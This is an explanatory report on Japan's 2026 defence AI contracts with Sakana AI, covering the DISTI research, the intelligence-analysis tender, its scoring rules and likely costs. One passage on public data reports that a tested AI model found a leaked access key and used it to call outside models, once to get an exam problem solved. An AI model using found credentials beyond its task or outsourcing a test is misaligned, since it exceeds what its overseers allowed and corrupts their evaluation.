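# Japan's commission to Sakana AI for a military intelligence analysis system

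## Who are the buyer, the supplier and the user?

In March 2026 Sakana AI, an artificial-intelligence company in Tokyo, announced a research contract with DISTI, an institute of Japan's Ministry of Defense. The research runs through fiscal 2027 and aims to produce software that would help the Ground Self-Defense Force (GSDF), Japan's army, analyse the information it gathers. In the same month a separate tender opened for AI to support analysts at the Defense Intelligence Headquarters, the ministry's central intelligence body, and Sakana AI was later reported to have won that too. Because the two projects share a supplier, a ministry and much of their subject, this report calls the army project the DISTI contract and the other the Headquarters contract.

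The DISTI contract runs "through fiscal 2027", which means until 31 March 2028. Japan's budget year starts on 1 April and is named after the calendar year in which it starts, so the March 2026 announcement fell in the last weeks of fiscal 2025. As of early December 2026, the contract has just under sixteen months left.

### The ministry and its parts

The Ministry of Defense runs the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), whose ground, maritime and air services all date from July 1954. The ministry was a Defense Agency until January 2007, according to the timeline in the Japan Ministry of Defense's *About Ministry*. The Japan Ministry of Defense's *About JMOD* shows the Ground Self-Defense Force (GSDF), the Defense Intelligence Headquarters and the procurement agency as separate parts of the same organization.

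The procurement agency is the Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA), which opened in October 2015 to buy and research equipment. It is an external bureau of the Ministry of Defense, which means it is part of the ministry but has its own organisation. Since October 2024, ATLA has included the Defense Innovation Science and Technology Institute (DISTI), whose job is to turn new technology, much of it civilian, into military capability.

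In *防衛イノベーション科学技術研究所 １年間の成果と今後の課題について*, a set of slides on DISTI's first year, its director, Katayama (2025), described two kinds of project. The first is modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds long-shot research. DISTI hires an outside expert to manage each of these projects, which begins with about two years of preliminary work and, if it passes a review, continues with about three years of full research. The second is modelled on the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. For these projects, DISTI looks for existing technology and aims to have soldiers using the result about three years after a project starts. Katayama's examples include a swarm of small unmanned boats that monitors the sea and a smartphone-like terminal that shows a commander each soldier's position and physical condition.

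Corey Lee Bell, who covers Japanese defence for an Australian trade magazine, places Sakana AI's contract in the track for existing technology. He calls that track DARPA-inspired, but according to Katayama it is modelled on DIU. The difference affects what to expect, because a DIU-style project is supposed to end with something a unit can use, while a DARPA-style project can fail for years and still count as money well spent.

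Under the DISTI contract, DISTI is the buyer on behalf of ATLA and the ministry, Sakana AI is the researcher, and the GSDF is the intended user. DISTI has bought research, and the GSDF would get a working system only if the ministry adopted the results. Adoption is not automatic, since Katayama's list of problems still open after a year includes matching start-ups with defence manufacturers and with the people who would operate their products.

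The user in the Headquarters contract is the Defense Intelligence Headquarters, which dates from 1997. It gathers information by many means, analyses and evaluates it, and supplies the results to the rest of the ministry, according to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Organization and Activities of Ministry of Defense and Self-Defense Forces* (2020). An army unit mostly needs to know what is in front of it, while readers of the Headquarters' reports may be deciding what Japan should do next month. The Headquarters advertises itself to recruits as Japan's largest intelligence organisation. Its recruitment brochure, *職員採用パンフレット 2026*, lists departments for radio signals, for imagery and geography, and for analysis, among others. The brochure also quotes the National Defense Strategy of December 2022, in which the cabinet gave the Headquarters the central role in Japan's response to information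 warfare, meaning the use of true or false information to sway another country's public and leaders.

### From a question to a report

Both users depend on analysts to turn information into intelligence. MAMOR's *飛行機型の無人偵察機も導入!?*, an article on how the GSDF gathers information, uses "information" for the raw material that soldiers collect and "intelligence" for that material once somebody has analysed it.

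Suppose forty foreign fishing boats are off a small Japanese island one morning, where a dozen would be normal. An official in Tokyo wants to know whether somebody is preparing a landing. Nobody can answer that directly, so the analyst breaks it into smaller questions that evidence could settle. When did the boats arrive, and from which ports? Are there naval or coastguard ships behind them? Did the same thing happen at this time last year?

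The next step is collection. *情報戦への対応を含む情報力強化の取組*, the intelligence chapter of the Japan Ministry of Defense's 2023 white paper, lists the ministry's sources: military radio traffic and emissions from electronic weapons, satellite images, patrols by ships and aircraft, public information, exchanges with other countries' defence bodies, and reports from defence attachés, the officers posted to Japanese embassies. For the forty boats, these might provide a satellite picture six hours old, a patrol aircraft's photographs, some radio chatter in a foreign language, a weather forecast and several hundred social media posts.

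Most of this is unusable until someone has translated the chatter, established when and where each item comes from, and removed the repeats. This sorting shows, for example, that a widely shared video of boats "setting out for the island" is two years old. The analyst can weigh explanations against each other only after the sorting is done. If the crews are sheltering from a storm, the boats should be on the downwind side of the island and leave when the wind drops. If a government has organised the gathering, the crews may have switched off their position transmitters within the same hour, and a naval ship may be waiting nearby. Evidence is useful if it fits one explanation and not the other, so the age of the boats, which fits both, doesn't help.

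The report to the official may be a single page. It gives a judgement (the boats are probably sheltering from the weather), some indication of how sure the analyst is, and what would change the analyst's mind, such as boats that stay put after the wind has dropped. The official then asks another question, and the work starts again. Analysts use the term all-source analysis for combining many kinds of source into one assessment for a decision-maker.

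If a commander reads the page and sends a second patrol aircraft, that order belongs to command and control rather than intelligence work. Command and control is the people, procedures and systems by which commanders understand a situation and direct their forces. The two activities feed each other, since the aircraft brings back new photographs, but they carry different risks. A sceptical reader may still catch a mistake in an assessment before anyone acts on it, whereas ships move in response to a mistaken order.

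AI could help at nearly every stage of this work. A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of text plausibly. A program that does this well enough can also translate, summarise and answer questions, so it could summarise the several hundred posts in a paragraph. A vision-language model takes in images as well as text and answers in text, so the analyst could give it the patrol photographs and ask how many boats have their nets out. An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out several steps with tools such as search. If asked whether boats gathered off the island last year, it might search old news, find three reports, compare their dates and write up the result.

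All of them can produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. The summary of the posts might include a naval vessel that no post mentions, in a sentence that reads as smoothly as the true ones. In the case of the forty boats, that invented ship would shift the judgement from boats taking shelter towards a planned operation.

### Sakana AI

David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded Sakana AI in July 2023. Ha, the chief executive, traded interest rates for Goldman Sachs in Japan before leading Google Brain's research team in Tokyo. Jones, the chief technology officer, co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need" with seven others. The paper introduced the Transformer, the design underlying modern language models. Ito, now chairman, began his career in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and later held executive posts at the online marketplace Mercari and at Stability AI, a maker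 of image-generating models, according to Sakana AI's company profile.

*Sakana* is Japanese for fish. At a symposium in October 2026, Ha said that intelligence lies in the school and not in the single fish (Sakana AI, 2026), and most of the company's research has followed from that idea. Developers usually improve a model by making it bigger, giving it more data and training it for longer. Sakana AI has instead looked for ways to get more out of models that others have already trained. Its Evolutionary Model Merge method blends the internal numbers of several openly available models in varying proportions, tests the blends, keeps the best and blends again. This cannot work for closed models, whose owners do not release those numbers, so for them the company wrote a search procedure that gives a problem to several models, pursues the promising answers and drops the rest. Another of its systems,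 the Darwin Gödel Machine, is an agent that rewrites its own code. The best known is probably The AI Scientist, a set of agents that goes from a hypothesis through experiments to a finished paper.

When Sakana AI announced its latest funding, it argued that Japan started late and cannot realistically match American or Chinese spending on computing power, so the country should focus on adapting strong existing models to its own needs. This approach is cheap, but it leaves the company dependent on what others choose to release. The company may become less dependent with Sawara, the working name for a family of language models that it will train from scratch. It announced the models at the October symposium and hopes to release a first small one in spring 2027, about when the last year of the DISTI contract begins.

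In November 2025 The Japan Times (2025) reported a ¥20 billion funding round that valued Sakana AI at ¥400 billion ($2.6 billion), making it Japan's largest start-up ever. The company's announcement, updated in April 2026, gives ¥32 billion for the completed round, a valuation of about ¥432 billion ($2.7 billion) and a total of about ¥66 billion raised since 2023. The two valuations differ by roughly $100 million, a minor difference because the extra ¥12 billion of investment accounts for some $75 million of it.

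Sakana AI has many shareholders, both Japanese and American. The bank Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group is a prominent backer and a customer, and Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Fujitsu have invested too. The American investors include the chipmaker Nvidia, Google, the venture firms Khosla Ventures, Lux Capital and New Enterprise Associates, and In-Q-Tel, which makes strategic investments for the United States government. Fujitsu also has its own two-year ATLA contract, which Bell describes, for AI agents that would support military commanders.

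Sakana AI's defence work began in 2025. That March, ATLA and DIU held the US-Japan Global Innovation Challenge in Tokyo, a competition with two themes: detecting biological threats, and judging whether information is accurate in order to counter disinformation. Companies had a month to write a proposal. Sixty entered, and the judges chose six finalists for each theme, who presented on 19 March. For the biological theme, Sakana AI proposed forecasting outbreaks by combining AI models with a simulation of how people move around a city. For the disinformation theme, it proposed a tool that detects AI-generated images and explains its results.

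Sakana AI's headline about winning an award was accurate but a little generous, because two American firms, PHC Global and PeakMetrics, took the first prizes. Sakana AI was the only company to reach the final in both themes and received a third award, which it calls the "Innovative Spirit Award" in English. The Japanese name in Katayama's slides is closer to "fighting spirit", and he says the company received it for passing the paper screening in both themes. So the judges were rewarding a newcomer's breadth and promise, but they preferred another company's solution in each theme. Katayama presents such competitions as one of the ways DISTI finds start-ups for the research track that Sakana AI joined a year later, though nothing in his account connects the contract to the award.

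In May 2025 Ha told a news conference in Tokyo that Japan needed its own know-how in defence AI because Washington might use access to AI services as a bargaining chip, The Japan Times (2025) reported. In June the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications picked Sakana AI for a project on technology against false information online. In November Motoki Sato, who leads the company's defence work, spoke at ATLA's technology symposium. His slides, *防衛分野における最先端AIの活用* (Sato, 2025), named two lines of work: drones and other unmanned craft that steer themselves, and the analysis of public information, especially social media, for national intelligence. Sato is now also chief operating officer of Sakana Defense K.K., the subsidiary that Sakana AI set up in November 2026 to keep highly classified work separate from the rest of the firm, as Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Japan's Sakana AI Sets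 Up Defense-Related Unit*.

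## What did Japan commission from Sakana AI in March 2026?

On 13 March 2026 Sakana AI announced that it had won a tender from DISTI for research on AI that analyses several kinds of data and helps people make decisions. Bell, in *Japan's ATLA promotes open innovation on defence-related AI*, summarises the press release, which gave two main aims. The first is a system that uses images, sound and other data from land, sea and air to speed up decisions, such as how to allocate resources, and improve Japan's command and control. The second is a small vision-language model for drones and portable control terminals, to make them "capable of rapid and efficient situation reporting and information management".

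Bell's account and ATLA's lists of negotiated contracts for March 2026 don't confirm the cost, that the GSDF is the intended user, or that the research runs through fiscal 2027. The user and the date are both plausible. Portable terminals suit soldiers on foot, and the electronics company NEC aims to finish another AI project for DISTI by fiscal 2027, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Japan defence agency sponsors NEC work on underwater accoustics*. But Bell's summary of the release mentions data from land, sea and air, and refers to Japan's command and control as a whole, so the navy and air force might use the results too.

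Sakana AI announced on 13 March that it had won the contract. This is certainly not the contract for the Defense Intelligence Headquarters, which companies could still apply for until 23 March, according to the ministry's tender notice.

### From sensors to a decision

Any system that combines data from different sensors has to solve roughly the same problems. Suppose a GSDF company is guarding a small island at night. A microphone on the shore picks up engine noise, and four minutes later a drone's heat-sensing camera shows warm shapes on the water. The software first has to place both detections on the same clock and the same map. Then it has to judge whether the same boats could have produced both, which is unlikely if the noise came from the north and the shapes are south of the island.

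If the two match, combining them can help a lot. Suppose somebody tries to land on one night in a hundred, and on such a night the engine noise is ten times as likely as on any other, and the warm shapes twenty times as likely. The noise alone raises the chance of a landing from 1% to about 9%, and the shapes alone raise it to about 17%. Together they raise it to about 67%, because the two factors multiply to 200, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 200 to 99.

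The multiplication is valid only if nothing harmless tends to cause both signals at once. A fishing boat, for example, makes noise and gives off heat, so the second sensor adds little on a coast with many fishing boats. A system that multiplied anyway would assign high confidence to false alarms.

Suppose the commander has two drones and wants to check the harbour and a ridge. The first drone could reach the harbour in 10 minutes or the ridge in 12. The second would need 14 minutes to reach the harbour or 40 to reach the ridge. If the commander sends the nearest drone to the harbour, the other won't reach the ridge for 40 minutes. If the drones swap targets, both places are checked within 14. This is easy to see with two drones, but there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to pair twenty drones with twenty places, so a tired officer will settle for a decent pairing instead of finding the best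 one.

Computers have handled this kind of problem well for decades. Deciding how much the harbour matters compared with the ridge is harder, because that depends on which threats the commander expects. If the commander is wrong, the software will produce a plan that is efficient but designed for the wrong threat.

The DISTI contract therefore goes beyond intelligence analysis, the work of combining data into a picture of the situation. It also covers allocating resources, which is part of command and control. Bell writes about speeding up such decisions and does not suggest that the software would make them alone. Still, a commander who gets a finished plan in seconds has less reason to recheck the evidence than one whose staff spent an hour arguing about it.

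The small model would run on a drone or a soldier's handheld device. Sakana AI showed a relevant technique, TAID, at ATLA's defence industry exhibition in December 2025. TAID is a form of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The company says it can make capable models small enough for mobile phones and small drones.

### How DISTI selects and tests

The project belongs to DISTI's *jisshō-gata* breakthrough research, which Bell translates as "Breakthrough Empirical Research". *Jisshō* means proving something by trying it out, so "demonstration research" would be closer. *実証型ブレークスルー研究の進捗について* (2025), a set of slides by DISTI's project unit, shows advanced civilian technology passing through this research into use by military units. According to the slides, DISTI combines technologies from start-ups and other outside bodies to create, as early as possible, the capabilities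 needed for future fighting.

DISTI first has to find the technology, and competitions such as the one Sakana AI entered in 2025 help it do so. ATLA also runs contests open to almost anybody. Bell writes that early in 2026 ATLA gave cash prizes and the chance of further work to eight small firms and independent developers, after thousands of developers had submitted algorithms for simulated air combat.

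Next, DISTI chooses a company. *公共調達の適正化について*, the disclosure of contracts DISTI awarded without competitive bidding in March 2026, lists four, awarded by two methods. In a proposal competition, applicants submit plans and officials pick the best. A national materials laboratory won ¥1.2 billion this way for research on ceramics that withstand extreme heat, and a drug company won ¥28 million to study nutrition that bypasses the gut. In the other method, DISTI publishes the qualifications a company must have and invites applications. If only one company applies, DISTI negotiates with it. DISTI awarded two contracts this way, one for ¥644 million for a device that controls the path of radar beams and one for ¥1.41 billion for solid rocket motors.

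Neither method does much to lower the price. All four contracts were priced at 99.9% or more of the ceiling DISTI had set. The qualifications can also be narrow. Applicants for the radar contract needed knowledge from an earlier study of the same device, which gives a large advantage to whoever did that study.

Sakana AI may have received the commission by a third route, ordinary competitive bidding, since Bell writes that it "won a tender". That would also explain why the company is not on DISTI's list.

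The research comes next and includes trying things out. According to DISTI's leaflet on its DARPA-style projects, the manager uses the preliminary years to turn a rough direction into a plan. The review that follows allows DISTI to stop a weak project before the expensive part begins. Sakana AI's track starts from technology that already works somewhere, so DISTI can aim for quicker results.

A start-up is most likely to get stuck at the last stage, use in units. Its research can succeed and still no part of the armed forces may have the money or staff to take over the work. The ministry has tried to make this stage easier. In late February 2026, according to Bell, ATLA announced a "Fast Pass Procurement" programme and a body to support start-ups, and the ministry set up its own Small Business Innovation Research system, which funds research by small companies.

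### What it may have cost

The March 2026 list for ATLA's headquarters has more than forty entries, and Sakana AI isn't among them either. Its absence doesn't cast doubt on the contract, because both lists leave out contracts awarded by competitive bidding, and the parties may have signed in an earlier month and announced the deal later.

The NEC project gives the best idea of the scale of Sakana's commission. It is also AI research for DISTI by a Japanese company, although it belongs to the DARPA-style track. NEC is training a large model on underwater sound, much as others train language models on text. ATLA's headquarters signed the contract on 31 March 2026 for ¥1.13 billion, about $7 million. No other company applied. The requirements included knowledge from an earlier study on building such models, experience of detecting ships and submarines, and the ability to train on data that nobody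 outside the project can see.

DISTI's three research contracts on its own March list cost between ¥644 million and ¥1.41 billion, so a similar price for Sakana AI's work would not be unusual. The comparison is loose because a rocket motor and a language model need very different equipment. ATLA tends to buy research in instalments. The titles of the NEC contract and all three DISTI research contracts include "Part 1", so the total cost of each project may be higher.

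Whatever its price, the contract probably matters little to Sakana AI's finances. A contract as large as NEC's would equal less than 2% of the ¥66 billion that Sakana AI has raised since 2023. Access to the armed forces is probably worth more, because a company that wants to sell to them needs to learn how soldiers work, which is hard to do from outside.

### Why the army wants faster analysis

For part of the GSDF's planning, staff officers still gather around a large map, move pieces that stand for units, and brainstorm what the enemy could do and how to respond. *意思決定迅速化技術の研究* (2025), a set of slides by an AI laboratory at ATLA, describes research to semi-automate this work by building AI into the GSDF's command and control system. The laboratory wants to save staff time, give commanders fuller information, react faster when the enemy changes its behaviour, and ease the load on soldiers.

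The slides explain the military benefit using the OODA loop, a model of decision-making in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A side that completes the loop faster can act before its opponent has finished responding to the last move. According to the laboratory, judging the situation and devising and comparing responses take the most time and effort, so it wants AI to help with those steps. Its diagram of the future shows one AI playing the enemy and another playing Japan's side to predict how a battle might develop.

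A chess program similarly searches ahead through possible moves and replies, but it has the complete rules and the position of every piece. A staff officer may not know where half the enemy's units are, and the enemy can act in ways no manual describes. The predictions therefore depend heavily on how closely the software's simulated enemy resembles the real one.

The laboratory also can't simply write down what the software should do and hire somebody to build it. GSDF manuals explain how the army fights, but much of the analysis around the map follows habits and judgements that nobody has written down. The developers have to learn these from experienced soldiers, who often can't describe what they know until they see somebody get it wrong. For example, an early version might send an armoured unit down the shortest road, and an officer would point out that the bridge there is too weak for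 tanks.

For this reason the laboratory works in short cycles, a method software companies call agile development. The team builds one part of the system, then shows it to the people with authority over the project, who accept or reject each improvement. Before the next cycle, the team also reviews how the work went and what to change. But every cycle takes up the time of experienced officers, the people the army wants to relieve.

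Sakana AI's system for allocating resources would face the same difficulty, because good models and plenty of computing power will not provide information about which roads a Japanese tank commander avoids after heavy rain. However, the laboratory's slides don't mention Sakana AI, and the laboratory belongs to a different ATLA institute from DISTI.

### The Field Intelligence Unit

Some of the army's intelligence problems have little to do with slow analysis. *Interne Dokumente zeigen Probleme bei Japans Militärnachrichtendienst* (Ziegler, 2026) reported in October on internal documents that show a GSDF intelligence unit for missions abroad struggling with its job. This is apparently the Field Intelligence Unit, which the GSDF created in 2007 to gather intelligence and build local contacts for overseas deployments. The unit's activities in Japan had by then been in the news for three months.

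The Kumamoto Nichinichi Shimbun, a regional newspaper, broke that story in July. According to Xinhua's *Japan Self-Defense Forces suspected of violating citizens' privacy* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's report, most of the unit's 50 to 60 members were in fact collecting personal information on civilians inside Japan. They kept files on thousands of people without their consent, including university professors and non-profit staff. The files covered family circumstances, debts, spending habits and criminal records, and assessed each person's attitude to Japan and the SDF. The unit stored and shared them internally but didn't register them as official documents. A former member told the newspaper there were "no clear boundaries" on how to obtain the information.

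In November, further Japanese reports described a checklist that extended to beliefs and sexual orientation, according to Xinhua's *Japan's GSDF intelligence unit secretly compiles profiles of citizens, reports say* (2026). The unit justified this by saying it had to assess potential intelligence sources. Intelligence units normally do this, but thousands of files are a lot for a unit of this size, and the reports don't give the number of people who became sources.

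Xinhua, China's state news agency, has an obvious interest in stories that embarrass the Japanese army, but here it was passing on Japanese reporting, and the main claim has separate support. Tansa, a Japanese investigative news organisation, obtained a document from the unit and reported in July that the unit had looked into citizens' "patriotism". In the article's headline, Tansa also challenges the defence minister, Koizumi, over the view that this was "not inappropriate". The ministry first said that it had been unaware of the matter and would need time to check the facts. In September, *陸自・現地情報隊に関する5文書、防衛省が開示決定を1年延長* (Tomonaga, 2026) reported that the ministry had then postponed for a year its decision on whether to release five documents about the unit.

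None of these reports connects the unit with Sakana AI or the DISTI contract, but they complicate the case for AI. If a unit that should gather intelligence abroad spends most of its effort on professors at home, the army will be short of foreign information, and faster software will only process the little it has more quickly. A system that combines everything the army knows would also miss unregistered files, and if somebody added them anyway, analysts would have trouble tracing where a claim about a person came from.

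### Fujitsu's parallel contract

Three days before Sakana AI's announcement, Fujitsu (2026) announced its own contract with ATLA for AI to support commanders. The contract dates from fiscal 2025, and the research starts from an existing prototype of an experimental device for rapid decision-making. The ATLA laboratory's research has almost the same name, so Fujitsu is probably continuing the work that began with the map table.

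Fujitsu's design uses several AI agents, each with a different role and data, that work together on problems too complex for one model. In military planning, one agent might track fuel and ammunition while another analyzes the terrain and a third represents the enemy's side. According to Bell, ATLA hopes such a system would let commanders decide faster with fewer staff. Fujitsu also wants to develop a language model that lets people direct drones through complicated tasks with simple written instructions.

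Both contracts are meant to help commanders decide faster, but they differ most clearly in how they would use drones. Sakana AI's small model would write reports from drone imagery, while Fujitsu's model would convert people's written input into instructions for the drone. An army could use both, although neither company has announced a plan to connect them.

ATLA is also trying two ways of bringing start-ups into defence. DISTI hired Sakana AI directly. Fujitsu's contract instead requires the large company to work with Japanese start-ups, so Fujitsu launched an accelerator, a programme that gives selected young companies money and other help. It held an information session on 12 March and planned to name the successful applicants in June. A start-up that joins can leave much of the dealing with the ministry to Fujitsu, but it then has to go through Fujitsu to reach the soldiers who would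 use its software. Sakana AI has more direct access to those soldiers but has to manage the relationship with the ministry itself.

### Research before a purchase

Fujitsu, like Sakana AI, has sold research rather than a working system. A research contract can end in a prototype that works well in a demonstration, but a system for daily use also needs secure computers, trained operators, and repair staff available at all hours. These are expensive even during trials. ATLA's March list includes ¥2.04 billion for the IT company NTT Data to run a cloud service for research on combat-support AI, nearly twice the price of NEC's research contract.

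The ministry also plans to adopt Japanese-developed AI for the SDF's command and control systems, and a Sakana AI model is among the candidates, according to *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit*, published on 30 November 2026. The company's new subsidiary aims to win orders for those systems and for drones, but Sakana AI was still competing for that work more than eight months after the DISTI announcement.

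## What is the separate contract for the Defense Intelligence Headquarters?

On 6 March 2026, a week before Sakana AI announced the DISTI contract, the Ministry of Defense invited companies to survey and test AI for its intelligence analysts. The contract's Japanese title translates roughly as "survey and demonstration of AI functions needed for all-source analysis". Companies had until 23 March to apply to the analysis department of the Defense Intelligence Headquarters. Sakana AI won this contract too and is now working on both.

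### The problem the ministry described

The analysts write reports for people who set policy or direct operations, whom the ministry calls "customers" in its tender notice. They rely on training, private study and experience, so the quality of a report and how much the information is used afterwards depend largely on who writes it. For example, an analyst who has watched one stretch of coast for ten years may remember an earlier gathering of boats similar to a new one, while a successor may not know that a file on it exists.

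The amount of material makes this worse. According to the ministry, people are close to the limit of what they can collect comprehensively, analyse quickly and accurately, and store in a form that others can reuse. The material also varies in quality, and some of it is useful only in combination. For example, a fuel delivery to a small port or a cancelled ferry means little by itself, but an analyst might want to know more if both happened in the same week that forty fishing boats appeared off a nearby island.

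The ministry also worries about falling behind other countries' defence authorities, which are using AI to spread confusion and to speed up their own decisions. It wants to detect and predict an opponent's options in advance. This is much more ambitious than producing better files, and the contract does not require the supplier to prove that AI can do it.

The ministry accepts that a commercial chatbot would help, but doesn't consider such products reliable enough for all-source analysis. The information they collect may be wrong, old or incomplete, they hallucinate, and their training data may be biased. A model that learned mostly from English-language news, for example, might describe a dispute between Asian countries much as American newspapers do. Sakana AI's products also run on language models, so the company can't avoid these faults altogether and has to reduce them.

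### A trial, a survey and a study

The largest task is to build a prototype that analysts can try. Applicants had to propose a combination of language model, hardware and AI method, and say what improvement they expected from it. The method could be, for example, an AI agent or a recommender that suggests documents to analysts. Applicants also had to choose whether to use computers on the user's premises, a provider's cloud service, or a mix of the two.

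The choice of computers affects the choice of model. An organisation can usually run a model on its own machines only if the developer lets others download it, and the strongest models cannot be downloaded. JFinBench, a test Sakana AI published in November 2026 using six Japanese financial qualification exams, gives an idea of the gap. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a closed model, came first with 95.8 points out of 100, while the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83.4.

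Most models failed mainly because they lacked enough knowledge of Japanese rules. When Sakana AI gave them web access and other tools, they looked up the law, and the gap between the best closed and the best downloadable model shrank from 12.4 points to 4.4. Tax law differs greatly from military intelligence, but an analyst's assistant also needs a lot of specific knowledge. A system without an internet connection would need another source of that knowledge, such as a large library of documents on the same computers.

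The second task, which runs for the whole contract, is to survey AI in Japan and abroad that could help with all-source analysis, including technology still at the research stage. This creates a conflict of interest, because Sakana AI has to assess its competitors' products for a ministry to which it hopes to sell more of its own. The ministry asked for a comprehensive survey, but the notice contains no rule on how the supplier should handle this conflict.

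The third task is to identify technical, financial and legal problems that could arise if the ministry used AI to collect, analyse and manage information, and to suggest remedies. Legal questions might include whether an agent may copy a paid news archive, and what it may store about private citizens whose posts it reads.

The ministry expected to sign the contract in late May or early June 2026. The supplier would start designing the model at once and begin studying problems in the second half of fiscal 2026, which started on 1 October. Analysts should have a model to try by 1 April 2027. The supplier then has a year to improve it in response to their comments, and delivers a final report on all three tasks at the end of fiscal 2027.

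Applicants also had to explain how they would evaluate the trial, which is difficult. For example, officials could ask ten analysts about an event last year, five with the AI and five without, and compare their answers with what happened. The language model's training data may include the outcome, which would make the AI look better than it is. Using events from last week would solve that problem. But the ministry believes that results depend heavily on the individual analyst, so one brilliant person in a group of five could decide the comparison. Having each analyst work on some questions with the AI and some without would help, though it would take more of their time.

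### Public data on the computer, protected information on paper

The trial uses only public information, whether free or paid. This includes news and social media, and probably commercial satellite images and ship-tracking subscriptions. The trial excludes the military radio traffic and other secret material that the Headquarters normally combines with public sources.

In the case of the forty boats, the trial system could compare the weather forecast, the ships' public position signals and old newspaper reports, but it couldn't check them against an intercepted radio message. The trial can therefore test whether AI saves analysts time with public sources, but not whether it would give the right weight to a secret source that contradicts them. The ministry would need another test for that, on computers approved for secret information.

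Starting with public data is still sensible, because a leak or a mistake does less damage. But the questions analysts ask can be sensitive even when the answers are public. In an early JFinBench experiment, Sakana AI's researchers had left an access key for other companies' AI models in the working environment, and two of the models they were testing found it. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made 59 calls to outside models, including one asking a model to solve an exam problem. The researchers hadn't forbidden this, and they removed the key before the final evaluation. An agent that did the same at the Headquarters could reveal to an outside company which island the analysts were worried about.

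The supplier will also receive some protected information, which it must guard under the ministry's security rules for contractors and may handle only on paper throughout the contract. This protects the information from hacking, but it also prevents the software from using it directly. If the Headquarters lent Sakana AI's engineers an unpublished report as an example of good analysis, they could read it and adjust the system's instructions, but they couldn't put the report into the system.

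The winner has until 31 March 2027 to meet the ministry's full information security terms, and applicants earned credit if they could meet them earlier. Sakana AI set up its defence subsidiary on 27 November 2026, four months before that deadline, but doesn't link the subsidiary to this requirement. The ministry also gave credit for having enough people to do the work. Sakana AI didn't disclose how many people the subsidiary employs, according to *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit*.

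### How start-up status can decide the result

Applicants first had to pass several basic checks, such as whether their schedule matched the ministry's. Officials then gave each proposal up to 100 points. Seventy were for how well the proposal would solve the problem, how original and advanced its technology was, and whether its plan was realistic. The ministry marked the first criterion as the most important but didn't publish how it would divide the 70 points. To earn points for originality, a company had to offer more than an unmodified commercial chatbot, for example by limiting hallucinations or by keeping the same accuracy with less computing.

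The other 30 points depended on the kind of company applying. A start-up that applied alone received all 30 if the government had selected it for J-Startup, a programme for promising young companies, or if it had won one of two national start-up awards. Certain small companies with recognised technology received 20. A company from either group that applied jointly with a large firm or another business received 15, and a large firm on its own received none.

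Four invented applicants show how much difference this can make:

| Applicant | Proposal (out of 70) | Status points | Total | Rank by proposal | Final rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large electronics firm | 62 | 0 | 62 | 1 | 4 |
| Start-up with a large partner | 58 | 15 | 73 | 2 | 2 |
| Small technology company | 48 | 20 | 68 | 3 | 3 |
| J-Startup company applying alone | 45 | 30 | 75 | 4 | 1 |

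The start-up wins with the weakest proposal, and the electronics firm, which has the best one, comes last. A start-up with the full 30 points is certain to beat every large firm if its proposal scores at least 41 out of 70, because a large firm's total can't exceed 70. The rules also discourage start-ups from taking on large partners, since a start-up that does so loses 15 points and the partner has to improve the proposal's score by more than that to be worth having.

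The ministry says the technology is specialised and changes quickly, and it wants to draw on companies and research institutes that know it well. Start-ups also find it hard to compete on past government work because they have done little of it. But the status points depend on official lists and awards, so companies can qualify regardless of their wealth. Sakana AI, valued at about ¥432 billion, is unlikely to need as much help as a ten-person firm. Its score isn't public, so it is unclear whether the status points decided the result.

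Imaizumi (2026), in *防衛プライム8社は「下請け転落」をどう防ぐか？*, uses this contract as an example of a danger to Japan's eight largest defence manufacturers. He argues that if the ministry buys AI directly from start-ups, the manufacturers could lose the software, which is the most profitable part of their work, and be left with the hardware. Imaizumi is a consultant promoting a paid report on the subject, and one small research contract is weak evidence for such a large change. But the scoring did make it difficult for one of these manufacturers to win alone.

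Price played a limited part in the selection, although the ministry states that it did not consider price. One of the basic checks was that an applicant's quote did not exceed the reference amount of ¥320 million, and value for money counted towards the score for a realistic plan. But no formula rewarded the cheapest offer below that amount, so an applicant had little reason to quote ¥200 million if a bigger budget would pay for a better proposal.

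The ministry had used a different process for similar work in July 2025, when it announced a tender to survey and test language models that run on the user's own premises. That tender used ordinary competitive bidding judged on both price and quality, and bidders needed at least a C grade in the government's supplier ranking. The March 2026 tender was also open to companies with a D, the lowest grade, and to ungraded winners of government start-up awards.

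The applicant with the highest score received the first right to negotiate a contract, and the two sides then worked out the exact specifications from its proposal. Before that, officials could ask applicants to improve their plans. Only an applicant's permanent employees, not hired consultants, could answer for it. The ministry planned to choose its negotiating partner around April.

### Who won, and at what price

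Sakana AI confirmed the award on 30 November 2026, when it announced its defence subsidiary. The company lists two projects under way with the ministry and ATLA. One is the DISTI research, and the other has the same title as the March tender.

The date of the award is less clear. samsearch, a website for companies that sell to governments, reported that on 23 August 2026 the ministry awarded Sakana AI a contract to test agent-based intelligence analysis. Its only source is a social media post from that day, so this may just be the day the news spread. Sakana AI had about ten months to give analysts a model to try if the parties signed in early June as planned, or about seven if they signed in late August.

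Sakana AI's announcement doesn't mention a price. The only available figure is Imaizumi's, ¥329 million (about $2 million). That is ¥9 million, or just under 3%, more than the reference amount, and he doesn't explain the difference.

The higher price doesn't necessarily break the tender's rules. The check against ¥320 million applied to the quote submitted with the proposal, and the ministry described the reference amount as a guide that did not limit the final contract. Negotiations over the specifications may have added work, or the difference may be due to tax, though both explanations are guesses. The ministry didn't say whether the reference amount included Japan's 10% consumption tax, and a quote of ¥299 million before tax would come to ¥329 million with it.

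Either way, the contract is small, at less than a third of the cost of NEC's project on underwater sound. Spread over the 22 months from June 2026 to March 2028, ¥329 million comes to about ¥15 million a month, which would pay for a small team and some computing but not for training a large language model from scratch. Sakana AI will probably have to build the trial system largely from existing models.

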